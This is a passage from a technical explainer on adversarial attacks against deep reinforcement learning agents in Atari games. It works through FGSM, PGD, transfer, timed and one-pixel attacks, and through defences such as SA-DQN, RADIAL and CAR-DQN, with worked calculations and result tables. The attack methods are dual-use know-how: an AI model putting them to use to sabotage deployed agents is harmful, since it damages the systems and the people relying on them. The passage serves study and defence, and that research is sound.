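The effect of the other rules depends on how evenly the gradient is spread across the inputs. The table compares two gradients with the same average, one that is 0.02 at every input and one that is 0.2 at a tenth of the inputs and zero at the rest.

| Rule | Best perturbation | Shift, even gradient | Shift, concentrated gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum change | every input that matters changes by 0.001 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
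| Euclidean change | inputs change in proportion to their gradient | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| Total change | the most influential inputs change as far as they can | 0.56 | 5.6 |

An Atari screen is mostly background, so a concentrated gradient seems more likely, and an attacker would then benefit most from the total-change rule. The 5.6 figure is the least reliable in the table, because the linear approximation holds only near the original input and this attack changes some inputs by the maximum amount.

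### A small shift and a smaller action gap

In the example, the action gap between left and right is 0.02, so a shift of 0.56 is far more than enough to reverse the choice. Real gaps can be similarly small. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports that an agent trained on Seaquest with an improved version of DQN had an average action gap of about 0.04, while the average value of the states it visited was about 15. For that agent, a shift of 0.56 would be less than 4% of the average value but 14 times the average gap. An average gradient of 0.0014 would be enough to close a gap of 0.04.

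Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, suggest that narrow gaps between action values matter most for agents that act at short intervals, as in video games. In Atari, each choice lasts a fifteenth of a second. If the agent moves the paddle the wrong way for that long, it can usually recover, so the right and wrong moves have almost the same value.

The estimate also implies that an agent with few inputs should be harder to fool, since there are fewer small changes to add up. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) tested DQN on two tasks outside Atari with FGSM budgets of up to 0.05. Averaged across the budgets, an agent that landed a simulated spacecraft from 8 inputs kept 79% of its normal score, and one that drove on a simulated highway from 25 inputs kept 97%. These results fit the prediction but support it only weakly, because the tasks also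 differ from Atari in their networks, in the scale of their inputs and in how much harm a wrong move does.

### What the perturbations did to trained agents

Huang and colleagues tested the attack on Pong, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Chopper Command. For each game, they trained five networks with each of three methods (DQN, A3C and TRPO), starting from different random weights. They kept only networks that scored within 80% of the best one at the end of training, and at most three for each combination of game and method. Some combinations, such as A3C on Seaquest, had just one. Each result is an average over ten plays in which the attacker perturbed the agent's input throughout.

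These were white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the trained network, including its weights (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017, *Adversarial Examples*). Huang and colleagues also found that perturbations computed on one network often harm another network's performance.

All three training methods produced vulnerable agents. In many cases, a maximum change of 0.001 per input cut the score by half or more. For the same ε, perturbations under the total-change rule lowered scores the most, consistent with the estimate for a concentrated gradient.

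One total-change attack on a DQN agent in Pong painted a false ball below the real one. The agent had chosen a good move on the original screen, but with the false ball added, it missed the real ball and lost the point. The attack program was not programmed to recognize a ball. It only selected the inputs that most influenced the choice of move, so the example is evidence that this DQN was using the ball's position. Agents that fail when the opponent's paddle freezes or disappears may therefore depend on both the opponent and the ball. A person would notice the second ball, so this perturbation is more like a change to the game than the invisible perturbations are.

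DQN was generally the most susceptible of the three methods, especially to the maximum-change attack in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The comparison is rough because each combination had at most three networks. The amount of training may also have differed. A3C and TRPO each trained for 200 million steps, while Huang and colleagues give DQN's training time only as two days.

Later results don't show the same ranking. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares a new attack on Breakout agents with an FGSM baseline, using a Euclidean budget and averaging scores over ten runs.

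| Agent | No attack | FGSM | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 356 | 34 | 10% |
| A3C | 385 | 35 | 9% |
| TRPO | 416 | 35 | 8% |
| PPO | 427 | 41 | 10% |

DQN did no worse than the other agents here. These results don't refute the earlier finding, though, because an attack that removes about nine-tenths of every agent's score can hide differences that would appear with a smaller perturbation budget. The results do show that training action probabilities directly, as the other three methods do, doesn't protect an agent against a strong enough attack.

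### A change too small to store

Ordinary images store brightness in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, neighboring levels are 1/255, or about 0.0039, apart. A perturbation of 0.001 is invisible to people, and it is also lost to rounding when the image is stored this way. For example, a brightness of 110 is 0.4314 on the 0-to-1 scale. Adding 0.001 gives 0.4324, or about 110.3, which rounds back to 110.

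To deliver such a perturbation, an attacker has to change the pixel values after the agent's software has converted them to decimals and before they enter the network. Someone who tampered with the console's picture or a camera pointed at the screen could not do this. The threat model, which is the set of assumptions about what an attacker knows and can change, therefore has to include access to those converted values.

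The stack of four images creates another difficulty, described in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul and Marchal, 2021). FGSM computes a perturbation for the whole stack, but three of the images are already in the agent's memory when the fourth arrives, so the attacker would have to rewrite them at every decision. Tekgul and Marchal argue that anyone able to do this could simply overwrite the memory and wouldn't need a subtle perturbation. Speed is less of an obstacle, since computing an FGSM perturbation for their DQN agent in Pong took 1.3 milliseconds and the attacker had about 16 before the next frame.

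So the attack is an implausible way to sabotage a game-playing program, but it can still show that an agent's policy depends on something other than the state of the game. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that a classifier shouldn't react to differences smaller than the precision of its images, because such differences carry no information about what the image shows. The same applies to a policy, because two sets of inputs that round to the same picture represent the same moment of the game, and the same move is right for both. An agent shouldn't catch the ball with one set and miss it with the other.

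DQN also fails when the changes are large enough to store as ordinary pixel values. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) allowed each input to change by at most 1/255, or one brightness level. They used a stronger attack called projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. With ten steps, it reduced an undefended DQN's average score from 21 to −21 in Pong (from winning every point to losing every point), from 34 to 0 in Freeway, and from 1,308 to 56 in Bank Heist.

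### Random noise of the same size

Perhaps any small disturbance would have done as much harm. To check this, researchers compare computed perturbations with random noise.

The linear function predicts a large difference. Suppose each of the 28,224 inputs goes up or down by 0.001 at random, and the gradient of the Q-value difference is 0.02 everywhere. About half of the changes push the difference one way and half the other, so they mostly cancel. What remains typically grows with the square root of the number of inputs:

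0.001 × √28,224 × 0.02 = 0.001 × 168 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0034

That is 168 times smaller than the shift from FGSM, and less than a tenth of the average action gap measured in Seaquest.

Noise is also much weaker in experiments. In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song (2017) tested an A3C agent in Pong. Noise of up to 0.02 per pixel had little effect, while noise of up to 0.05 badly damaged its play. FGSM succeeded with limits of 0.001 and 0.005 per pixel. The agent's images had 42 by 42 pixels, or 1,764 inputs, so by the linear estimate noise would have to be about √1,764 = 42 times as strong as a computed perturbation to have the same effect. The 0.05 noise limit was 10 to 50 times the FGSM limits, so the estimate is at least in the right range. The agreement may be partly luck, because the noise only made pixels brighter. Part of it therefore brightened the whole picture,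 which doesn't cancel out in the same way.

Tekgul and Marchal compared the effects of noise and FGSM on DQN, PPO and A2C agents in Pong, Breakout and Freeway. Noise of up to 0.01 caused no significant drop in any agent's score. FGSM with the same limit lowered DQN's score from 21 to −21 in Pong and from 34 to 0 in Freeway. Of the nine agent-game combinations, only PPO in Freeway kept some of its score. *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2022) reports a similar result for PPO, which withstood random perturbations but hardly functioned under computed ones.

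A policy can therefore be stable under small pixel changes in nearly every direction and still change abruptly in a few. Testing an agent with random noise reveals little about those few directions, because random changes almost never line up with the gradient.

Kos and Song also mapped the agent's moves around a single Pong image. They shifted the image by varying amounts in the FGSM direction and in one random direction at right angles to it, and colored each point by the agent's move. If the network were linear near that image, a few straight lines would divide the map into large areas. Instead, the map had many small patches, even after Kos and Song merged buttons that have the same effect in Pong. This is further evidence that the linear account is incomplete, though some of the patches may come from random sampling. A3C samples its moves from a probability distribution, and each point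 shows the most common move in only seven draws. Where two moves were almost equally likely, neighboring points would have differed by chance.

### From wrong moves to lost games

A wrong move in a game changes the next screen, whereas misclassifying one photograph doesn't affect the next one. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that perturbations in reinforcement learning therefore compound over time.

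A single wrong move often does little harm. When Kos and Song perturbed only every tenth frame of Pong, with a budget of 0.001, the agent had nine clean frames in which to move its paddle back, and the attack was not very effective. When they reused the latest perturbation on those nine frames, the attack worked as well as one that computed a new perturbation for every frame. So the harm came from keeping the agent's choices wrong for long enough, and a perturbation computed for one screen still worked on the similar screens that followed.

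The action gap gives a rough idea of how the losses add up. A Q-value assumes that the agent plays well after the move in question, so the gap is the expected cost of taking the second-best move once. If an attacker forces the second-best move at every step, and each one costs the same, the total cost is

gap × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = gap / (1 − γ)

With a gap of 0.04 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, a common setting, this comes to 4. That would be about a quarter of the average value of 15 in Seaquest. Zhang and colleagues measured much larger losses, though in other games. For a score to collapse, the attack probably has to push the agent into moves worse than the second-best, or into situations where a mistake lowers the score far more than average. In Pong, moving the wrong way matters little while the ball is on the opponent's side but can lose the point when the ball is about to arrive.

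Zhang and colleagues proved an upper limit on the loss from the worst possible perturbations:

loss ≤ 2 × [1 + γ / (1 − γ)²] × (largest reward) × (largest change in action probabilities)

For DQN, the last factor is either 0 or 1, because a perturbation either leaves the move unchanged or replaces it. The factor is 1 if the attacker can change the move on even one screen. With γ at 0.99 and rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, the limit is then 19,802. The values in such a game can't differ by more than 200, so the theorem is informative only if the attacker can't change the move on any screen.

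Wrong moves may also take the agent to positions it rarely or never reached in training. Witty and colleagues found that their Amidar agent played badly from such positions with unaltered pixels. An attacked agent could therefore be losing points both because the current screen is perturbed and because earlier perturbations have led it to an unfamiliar position. Huang and colleagues perturbed the input throughout each game, so their scores combine the two effects. Stopping the attack partway through a game would separate them. If the agent soon played well again, the direct effect of the perturbations would account for most of the lost points.

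## Attacks with few pixels, few frames or no access to the network

In most of the attacks described so far, the attacker knew the network's weights and could change every input at every move. Researchers have removed these advantages, one at a time and then together, to see how much of the damage depends on them.

### Perturbations from a substitute network

An attacker who can't see the target's weights can train a substitute agent on the same game. The attacker then computes each perturbation from the substitute's gradient and adds it to the target's input.

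Huang and colleagues tried this with their DQN, A3C and TRPO networks under two assumptions. In the milder test, the attacker knows the target's architecture, training method and settings, but not its random initial weights, so the substitute is another network trained the same way. In the stricter test, the attacker doesn't know the training method either, so an A3C network might supply the perturbations for a DQN. They tested every pairing of their best networks.

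The perturbations did less damage when the attacker knew less about the target network. They worked best when computed from the target's own weights, less well from a substitute trained with the same method, and least well from one trained with a different method. Even the weakest attack lowered scores considerably in most games, especially when larger perturbations were allowed.

The total-change attack, which alters a few inputs by a lot, lost much less of its effectiveness. For most combinations of game and training method, it worked nearly as well with a substitute trained by a different method as with the target's own weights. This attack picks the most influential inputs, which may be much the same for any agent that plays well. For example, any Pong agent that watches the ball might react to the false second ball.

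Huang and colleagues published these results as curves, but He and colleagues, who also ran their Breakout attacks with a substitute, give exact scores:

| Agent | No attack | FGSM with the target's weights | FGSM with a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 356 | 34 | 118 |
| A3C | 385 | 35 | 120 |
| TRPO | 416 | 35 | 128 |
| PPO | 427 | 41 | 130 |

FGSM reduced each agent's score to about a tenth when the attacker had the network's weights, and to about a third without them. He and colleagues also developed a stronger attack that depended less on the weights. It takes earlier perturbations into account when generating the next one, and it reduced DQN's score to 7 points with the weights and 28 without them.

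### What the networks have to share

The linear estimate suggests that separately trained networks could produce these results even if they represented the game quite differently.

In the earlier example, a perturbation that matched the sign of the target's gradient at every input shifted the difference between two Q-values by 0.56. Suppose the substitute's gradient has the same sign as the target's at only 55% of the inputs. The changes at the other 45% push the wrong way, which leaves

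0.56 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.056

This is still more than the average action gap of 0.04 measured in Seaquest. If the signs agreed only by chance, the perturbation would work no better than random noise, and the typical shift would be about 0.003. Successful transfer is therefore good evidence that the networks' sensitivities are related, but the relation could be quite weak.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, Korkmaz (2021) tested whether perturbations transfer even between games. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the mathematical description of a task such as a game.) The agents were trained with Double DQN, a variant that reduces DQN's tendency to overestimate Q-values. Korkmaz computed a perturbation from one randomly chosen screen and added it to every screen of another episode or a different game. An attacker using this method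 doesn't need the target's weights or the current screen.

Korkmaz measured the damage as

impact = (normal score − score under attack) / (normal score − score from always taking the worst action)

An impact of 0 means no loss, and 1 means the agent did as badly as if it had always chosen the worst action. The table compares two ways of computing the pattern. The Carlini–Wagner method looks for the smallest change that alters the agent's move, and the elastic-net method also favors changing fewer inputs. The noise has the same Euclidean size as the patterns.

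| Game under attack | Elastic-net, same game | Elastic-net, other game | Carlini–Wagner, other game | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Road Runner | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| James Bond | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Crazy Climber | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Time Pilot | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Pong | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.05 |

A fixed pattern can do more harm than a new perturbation for each screen. In James Bond, new elastic-net perturbations had an impact of only 0.10 because they pushed the agent toward different moves on different screens. The fixed pattern kept pushing the agent toward one move, which stopped it from jumping far enough to clear obstacles.

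Korkmaz concludes that Atari games share "non-robust features", which help an agent choose good moves but which tiny changes can alter. Patterns from ordinary agents also harmed agents trained to resist perturbations. A pattern from Crazy Climber had an impact of 0.55 on these agents in Road Runner and 0.66 in Pong.

The evidence for shared features is uneven, though. In three of the six games, the Carlini–Wagner pattern from another game did no more harm than noise. The elastic-net patterns transferred much better, but noise is a poor control for them because it spreads a given amount of change over all the inputs, while the elastic-net method concentrates it on fewer. A few strongly changed pixels might disrupt any network of this design, whatever it had learned. Korkmaz could have checked this by moving the changed pixels to random positions and rerunning the attack.

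### Choosing when to attack

An attacker may also want to perturb only a few frames, to save effort or avoid detection. In Kos and Song's experiments on Pong, perturbing every tenth frame had little effect on A3C. They then perturbed a frame only when A3C's own estimate of its future reward, computed from the clean image, was above 1.4, which tends to happen when the agent is about to score. This attack was much more effective, although it perturbed about 120 frames per game, compared with about 125 for the first.

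Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used a different timing rule, based on how strongly the agent prefers its best move to its worst:

c = (probability of the most preferred move) − (probability of the least preferred move)

The attacker acts only if c is at least as large as a threshold β. For DQN, the probabilities again come from a softmax of the Q-values. In the earlier example, going left had a probability of 0.383 and staying put 0.242, so c is 0.14. Suppose the ball is about to arrive and the Q-values are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The probabilities are then about 0.51, 0.26 and 0.23, so c is 0.28. With β set to 0.2, the attacker would perturb only the second screen.

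On the chosen screens, Lin and colleagues used the Carlini–Wagner method to push the agent toward its least preferred move. They aimed to keep the change to each input below 0.007, which is just under two brightness levels. They tested DQN and A3C agents on Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command.

On average, attacking 25% of the moves lowered the score as much as attacking all of them. DQN was more vulnerable than A3C in most of the games, but not in Pong. At normal game speed, attacking a quarter of the moves still means almost four attacks per second. Lin and colleagues found the 25% figure by trying many values of the threshold β and picking the lowest attack rate that had the full effect. An attacker who had to set β in advance might need to attack more often.

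In He and colleagues' Breakout tests, when the attacker had DQN's weights, DQN scored 58 points under the timed attack and 34 under FGSM at every move, so the timed attack was weaker. When the attacker used a substitute network, the timed attack was stronger, and DQN scored 68 points under it and 118 under FGSM. Timing may not be the reason, because Lin and colleagues' method also computes its perturbations differently.

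Lin and colleagues also tried to steer an agent to a particular position. They trained a network to predict future screens from a sequence of moves. Their program sampled 2,000 sequences, kept the 400 whose predicted final screens were closest to the target, and sampled again from sequences similar to those. It then perturbed the agent's input to make the agent choose the first move of the best sequence, and repeated the search from the next screen.

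When the target was less than 40 moves away, the attack reached it more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where randomly appearing enemies made the screens harder to predict. An attacker can often dictate a whole series of moves. But the targets were positions that random moves had reached, so the experiment doesn't show that an attacker could lead the agent into any trap they chose.

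### One pixel and six moves

Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, combined all three restrictions. Their attacker couldn't see the weights, changed between one and ten pixels, and attacked only selected frames. They tested agents trained with DQN, PPO, A2C and ACKTR, which is similar to A2C but scales its training updates differently. The games were Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders, Seaquest, Qbert and Beam Rider.

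The attacker may show the policy any image and read off the probability of each move (for DQN, a softmax of the Q-values). A genetic algorithm uses these answers to search for pixels that make the following quantity positive:

(highest probability of any other move) − (probability of the original move)

A positive value means the agent's preferred move has changed. The search starts with ten random candidates, each a list of pixel positions and brightness changes. It keeps the best two, combines and randomly alters candidates to make new ones, and repeats until the move changes or it has tried 400 candidates.

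An 84 by 84 image has 7,056 pixels, so one pixel is about 0.014% of it, which Qu and colleagues round to 0.01%. Even changing that pixel in all four stacked images alters only 4 of the 28,224 inputs. In Breakout, changing one pixel on the selected frames cut every policy's score by more than half. In Qbert, changing two pixels reduced DQN's score from 10,000 to 0. Changing four pixels or fewer defeated most of the policies almost completely in most of the games.

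Whether changing one pixel counts as a small change depends on the measure. Turning it from black to white in all four images is a total change of 4, far below the 28.2 that the total-change rule allows with a budget of 0.001. But the pixel changes by up to 1, a thousand times the maximum-change limit at that budget, and a person could see it. In Breakout, the ball covers only a pixel or two once the code has shrunk the screen. A single bright pixel could therefore work like the false ball in Pong, although Qu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

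To choose the frames, Qu and colleagues measured how undecided the policy was, using the entropy of its move probabilities:

uncertainty = −(sum of p × log p over all moves) / log(number of moves)

The uncertainty is close to 0 when the policy gives one move nearly all the probability and equals 1 when all moves are equally likely. The attacker acts only when the uncertainty is below a threshold.

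Using this rule to change one pixel in an average of six frames per game lowered DQN's Breakout score from 224 to 13.7. An average game had 535 frames, and DQN chose one move per frame, so the attacker interfered with about 1% of the moves. At normal speed, the attacked frames last less than half a second in a game of about 36 seconds.

The rules of Breakout explain part of this collapse. The game ends after the player loses five balls, so six wrong moves are roughly one per ball. A person who made the wrong move at those six moments would probably lose too. Unlike a person, DQN could be made to choose wrongly by changing one pixel, and at moments when it preferred one move relatively strongly.

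PPO's score also fell steeply with only 27 attacked frames, but this doesn't show that DQN is more fragile than PPO. A softmax of similar Q-values gives nearly equal probabilities, so the uncertainty in the earlier example is 0.98 even though DQN would certainly go left. The rule therefore selects few of DQN's frames unless the threshold is close to 1. Qu and colleagues suggest this is why DQN seemed to withstand the timed attack in Pong and Seaquest until they raised the threshold almost to 1.

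The attack also requires fast, detailed access to the policy's output. Trying 400 candidates between two moves would take about 6,000 queries per second at normal game speed, and the attacker has to see the policy's probabilities, not just its move. The attacker can avoid many of these queries by starting from the pixels that worked on the previous attacked frame. In some cases those pixels worked again without any further search, much as Kos and Song's perturbations kept working for several frames.

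### Later agents

Newer training methods have not removed the problem. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research from 2021 to 2025, lists perturbed observations among the most studied attacks. It describes tests on strategy games in which attacks designed for DQN also worked against A2C and PPO. Attacks designed for A2C transferred too, but had to be applied more often. Wu and colleagues point out that researchers have no common framework for comparing attacks and defenses for neural networks in general, so it is hard to tell whether agents have become more or less vulnerable over time.

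In *SEBA*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) attacked Rainbow, the improved DQN that Rainbow-IQN builds on. Their attacker can't see the agent's weights but can show it images and observe its moves and rewards. One network learns to predict the agent's future reward under attack, and another learns to produce perturbations that lower this prediction. Training the two networks takes 400,000 queries to the agent, after which the attack needs none.

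Rainbow's score fell from 34 to 10 in Freeway, from 21 to 3 in Pong and from 8,858 to 982 in Alien when an attack changed each input by up to eight brightness levels. An attack that used the network's weights lowered the scores further, to 6, −21 and 443. PGD defeated DQN completely in Freeway and Pong with changes of only one brightness level, but this doesn't show that Rainbow is more robust, because PGD is a different attack and used the network's weights.

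*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions of Dreamer, an agent that learns to predict how its surroundings will change and trains on predicted sequences of events. The tests used simulated robot arms and other continuous-control tasks, where the agent sets quantities such as forces instead of choosing from a list of moves. They didn't include Atari games, so they are only indirect evidence about Atari-playing agents.

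The attacker had full access to the networks. One attack made what the agent saw conflict with what it had predicted. On four of the tasks, the agents scored between 51% and 61% of the maximum, averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.12, when the attacker perturbed every image. They scored 76% to 80% when it perturbed every second image, and 93% to 96% when it perturbed every fourth. These attacks came at fixed intervals, like Kos and Song's attack on every tenth frame of Pong, so they don't show whether a few well-timed perturbations would also be harmless.

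Attacking the first half of an episode generally did more damage than attacking the second half. Dreamer keeps a running memory, so an early error can affect its later choices even after the images are clean again. A perturbed image leaves DQN's input after four moves, though the agent may be in a worse position by then.

Zhang, Tan and colleagues found that perturbations also transferred between versions of Dreamer on the one task where they tested this, moving a simulated arm to a target. Averaged over budgets of up to 0.16, perturbations computed on the Dreamer-InfoNCE version left the other three with about 24% of the maximum score, and those computed on the original Dreamer left the others with about 45%.

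## Training Q-networks to resist perturbations, and what it costs

In image recognition, the standard defense against computed perturbations is to attack the network during training and teach it the correct labels for the perturbed images. Behzadan and Munir tried attacking DQN during training in 2017, and Zhang and colleagues later tested the method with half of the training frames under attack. In Pong, this lowered the agent's average score without an attack from 21 to 10.1, and the agent still lost every point when attacked.

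A DQN has no correct labels to copy, so it has to discover good moves by playing. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* points out that if the attacks during training are too strong, the agent may never collect the rewards it needs to learn from. Zhang and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning needed its own theory for this problem.

### When the agent sees a false state

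Their theory, the state-adversarial Markov decision process, extends the usual mathematical description of a game with a set B(s) for every state s. This set lists the states that an attacker may show the agent in place of s. Each step then has four parts:

1. The game is in state s.
2. The attacker picks a state ŝ from B(s) and shows it to the agent.
3. The agent chooses the action that its policy gives for ŝ.
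4. The game carries out that action in s, pays the reward and moves on from s.

In the Atari experiments, B(s) contains every input in which no pixel value differs from the true one by more than ε.

For a fixed policy, finding the strongest attacker amounts to solving an ordinary game in which the attacker's moves are the false states it shows the agent, and the agent's losses are the attacker's rewards. Finding the best policy against such an attacker is harder, because a best policy may not exist.

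Zhang and colleagues show this with a game of three states, which we can picture as rooms. At each step, the agent can stay where it is or move on, from room 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 back to 1. It earns a point for moving on from room 1 and for staying in room 2 or 3. The attacker can make any room look like any other. With a discount factor of 0.99, earning a point at every step gives a discounted total of 100.

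| Policy | Start in room 1 | Start in room 2 | Start in room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move on from room 1, stay in 2 and 3 (no attack) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The same policy, under attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose at random, under attack | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always stay, under attack | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on, under attack | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |

No policy does at least as well as every other policy from all three rooms. To earn the 100 points from rooms 2 and 3, the agent must always stay there. But the attacker can make those rooms look like room 1, so the agent must also stay whenever it sees room 1. It then earns nothing if it starts in room 1, where choosing at random would earn 50.

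The proof depends on requiring one policy to be best from every starting point. If the game always began in room 1, some policy would still do at least as well as any other. Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for another definition of the best policy, or letting the agent use its memory of earlier steps.

### A penalty for changing the preferred move

Zhang and colleagues' limit on the damage from perturbations is informative for DQN only if no allowed perturbation changes the agent's move. Their defense, SA-DQN, turns this condition into a penalty. For each screen s in a training batch, let a* be the action with the highest Q-value on the true screen. The penalty is the largest lead that any other action can gain over a* on a perturbed version of the screen, with a floor at −c, where c is a small positive number:

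penalty = max { max [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c }

The inner maximum runs over all ŝ in B(s) and all actions a other than a*. Training adds the penalty to the usual error in the Q-values.

Suppose the Q-values on the true screen are 0.81 for left and 0.79 for right, and the worst perturbation changes them to 0.78 and 0.83. The penalty is then 0.83 − 0.78 = 0.05, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. Once left leads by at least c on every perturbed version, the penalty stays at −c and no longer affects the weights.

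Finding the worst perturbation is difficult. PGD, the multi-step attack, can search for it but may not find it. A convex relaxation instead computes limits on the network's outputs that no allowed perturbation can exceed. Its simplest form, interval bound propagation, tracks ranges of values through the network. Suppose a unit computes 2x − y, with x = 0.5 and y = 0.3, and each input may change by 0.1. Its output is normally 0.7. The lowest possible output is 2 × 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.4 and the highest is 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.0, so the next layer works with the range from 0.4 to 1.0. The final ranges cover every allowed perturbation but are often too wide, because they allow every unit to reach its extreme at once, even if no single perturbation could cause that.

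A convex relaxation can also prove that a move is safe, meaning that no perturbation within the budget can change it. Zhang and colleagues trained SA-DQN with PGD and with a convex relaxation, both at a budget of 1/255, and counted the moves they could prove safe. They could certify no moves after training with PGD, but after training with the relaxation they certified every move in Pong and Freeway, 98% in Bank Heist and 48% in Road Runner. If every move in a game is certified, no attack within the budget can change that game's score. The guarantee covers only the screens that came up in the games tested.

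### Weighing mistakes by their cost

SA-DQN penalizes any change of the preferred move, even when the second-best move is almost as good. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, introduced RADIAL, which takes the cost of the mistake into account. It combines the ordinary loss with an adversarial one:

loss = κ × (ordinary DQN loss) + (1 − κ) × (adversarial loss)

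The constant κ, between 0 and 1, sets how much ordinary play counts. To get the adversarial loss, RADIAL uses interval bound propagation to compute the highest and lowest Q-value that each action could have within the perturbation budget. It then compares the action a that the agent took with every other action y:

difference = max { 0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, y) }

overlap = max { 0, highest Q(y) − lowest Q(a) + ½ × difference }

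adversarial loss = sum over y of (difference × overlap)

If the ranges of two actions don't overlap, no perturbation within the budget can reverse their order. The extra half of the difference sets a target safety margin between the ranges.

Suppose the earlier Q-values of 0.81 for left, 0.79 for right and 0.35 for staying put can each shift by 0.25 either way. If the agent went left, the overlap with right is 1.04 − 0.56 + 0.01 = 0.49, which adds 0.02 × 0.49 = 0.01 to the loss. The overlap with staying put is smaller, 0.60 − 0.56 + 0.23 = 0.27, but it adds more to the loss, 0.46 × 0.27 = 0.12. Training therefore concentrates on preventing the worse mistake, which is staying put.

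### The argument from the largest error

SA-DQN and RADIAL both add a second aim to ordinary training, which suggests that an agent has to give up some skill to become robust. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, argue that it usually doesn't. They make what they call a consistency assumption, that the truly best action is the same on every screen the attacker may show:

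best action in ŝ = best action in s, for every ŝ in B(s)

The best action here is the one with the highest true value, whatever the network estimates. Under this assumption, the policy that is best without an attacker is also best against one, because it picks the same move from any screen the attacker might show it. The assumption fails in the three-room game because the attacker can replace a room where staying is right with one where moving on is right.

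Li and colleagues support the assumption by proving that exceptions take up very little of the space of possible states. This is weak support, because real game screens also take up almost none of the space of possible pixel values. The assumption is still plausible for Atari, because moving the ball by one pixel changes some inputs by far more than 1/255, so a picture perturbed by at most 1/255 per input still shows where the ball is.

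If the best ordinary policy is also the best robust one, it's puzzling that DQN, which trains toward that policy, is so fragile. Li and colleagues attribute this to how training treats the Bellman error, the gap between a Q-value and its training target. Ordinary training makes this error small on average, but it can still be large in rare cases.

For example, suppose a screen is a single number between 0 and 1, and on every screen going left is worth 1 and going right is worth 0. A network estimates these values correctly except in 100 strips, spaced 0.01 apart and each 0.00001 wide, where it estimates the value of going right as 2. The strips cover 0.1% of the screens, so the average error for going right is 0.001 × 2 = 0.002, and the agent plays correctly on 99.9% of screens. But every screen is within 0.01 of a strip, so an attacker who can change the screen by up to 0.01 can make the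 agent go right every time.

Suppose instead that training keeps the largest error below 0.4. The network's value for left is then above 0.6 everywhere and its value for right is below 0.4, so no perturbation can reverse the choice. In general, to guarantee this, the largest error has to be less than half the true action gap. That is a strict condition for Atari, because with the average gap measured in Seaquest, no Q-value could be off by more than 0.02.

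Averaging the squares of the errors, or any higher power, doesn't solve the problem, because narrower strips keep that average small too. Li and colleagues prove that networks with this flaw can exist, not that DQN's training produces them. But Kos and Song found many small patches of different moves around a single Pong image, and these look similar to the strips.

Their agent, CAR-DQN, tries to reduce the largest error directly. For each stored step i, it finds the worst error on any perturbed version of the screen:

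eᵢ = max over ŝ in B(sᵢ) of | rᵢ + γ · max Q(sᵢ′, a′) − Q(ŝ, aᵢ) |

The target uses the true next screen, because the game moves on from its true state. CAR-DQN then gives the steps with larger errors more weight:

loss = sum of αᵢ × eᵢ, where αᵢ = exp(eᵢ / λ) / (sum of exp(eⱼ / λ) over the batch)

If λ = 1 and the worst errors at two steps are 0.1 and 1.1, the weights are 0.27 and 0.73, and the loss is 0.83 instead of the plain average of 0.6. The loss approaches the largest error as λ approaches 0, and the plain average as λ grows.

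So CAR-DQN searches for the worst case twice, once around each screen and once across the batch. Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that the first search contributes most of the robustness. When they averaged over the batch but kept the worst case around each screen, the agent still scored 20.7 in Pong, 30.9 in Freeway, 1,316 in Bank Heist and 36,760 in Road Runner under attack. When they used only the largest error in each batch, its Road Runner score was about 25,000 with or without an attack, because training used too few of the samples. It makes sense that the search around each screen matters more, because the strips can lie between the screens that the game produces, where ordinary training never measures an error.

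### Scores with and without an attack

The table gives average scores without an attack and under a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of ε = 1/255, or one brightness level. The scores for plain DQN, SA-DQN and RADIAL come from Oikarinen and colleagues, those for training on attacked frames come from Zhang and colleagues, and those for CAR-DQN come from Li and colleagues. SA-DQN and CAR-DQN are the versions that use a convex relaxation.

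| Agent | Pong | Freeway | Bank Heist | Road Runner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | 21 → −21 | 33.9 → 0 | 1,326 → 30 | 43,390 → 0 |
| DQN trained on attacked frames | 10.1 → −21 | 25.4 → 0 | 1,126 → 9 | 22,944 → 14 |
| SA-DQN | 21 → 21 | 30.0 → 30.0 | 1,238 → 1,237 | 45,870 → 44,300 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 21 → 21 | 33.2 → 33.4 | 1,350 → 1,350 | 44,495 → 44,445 |
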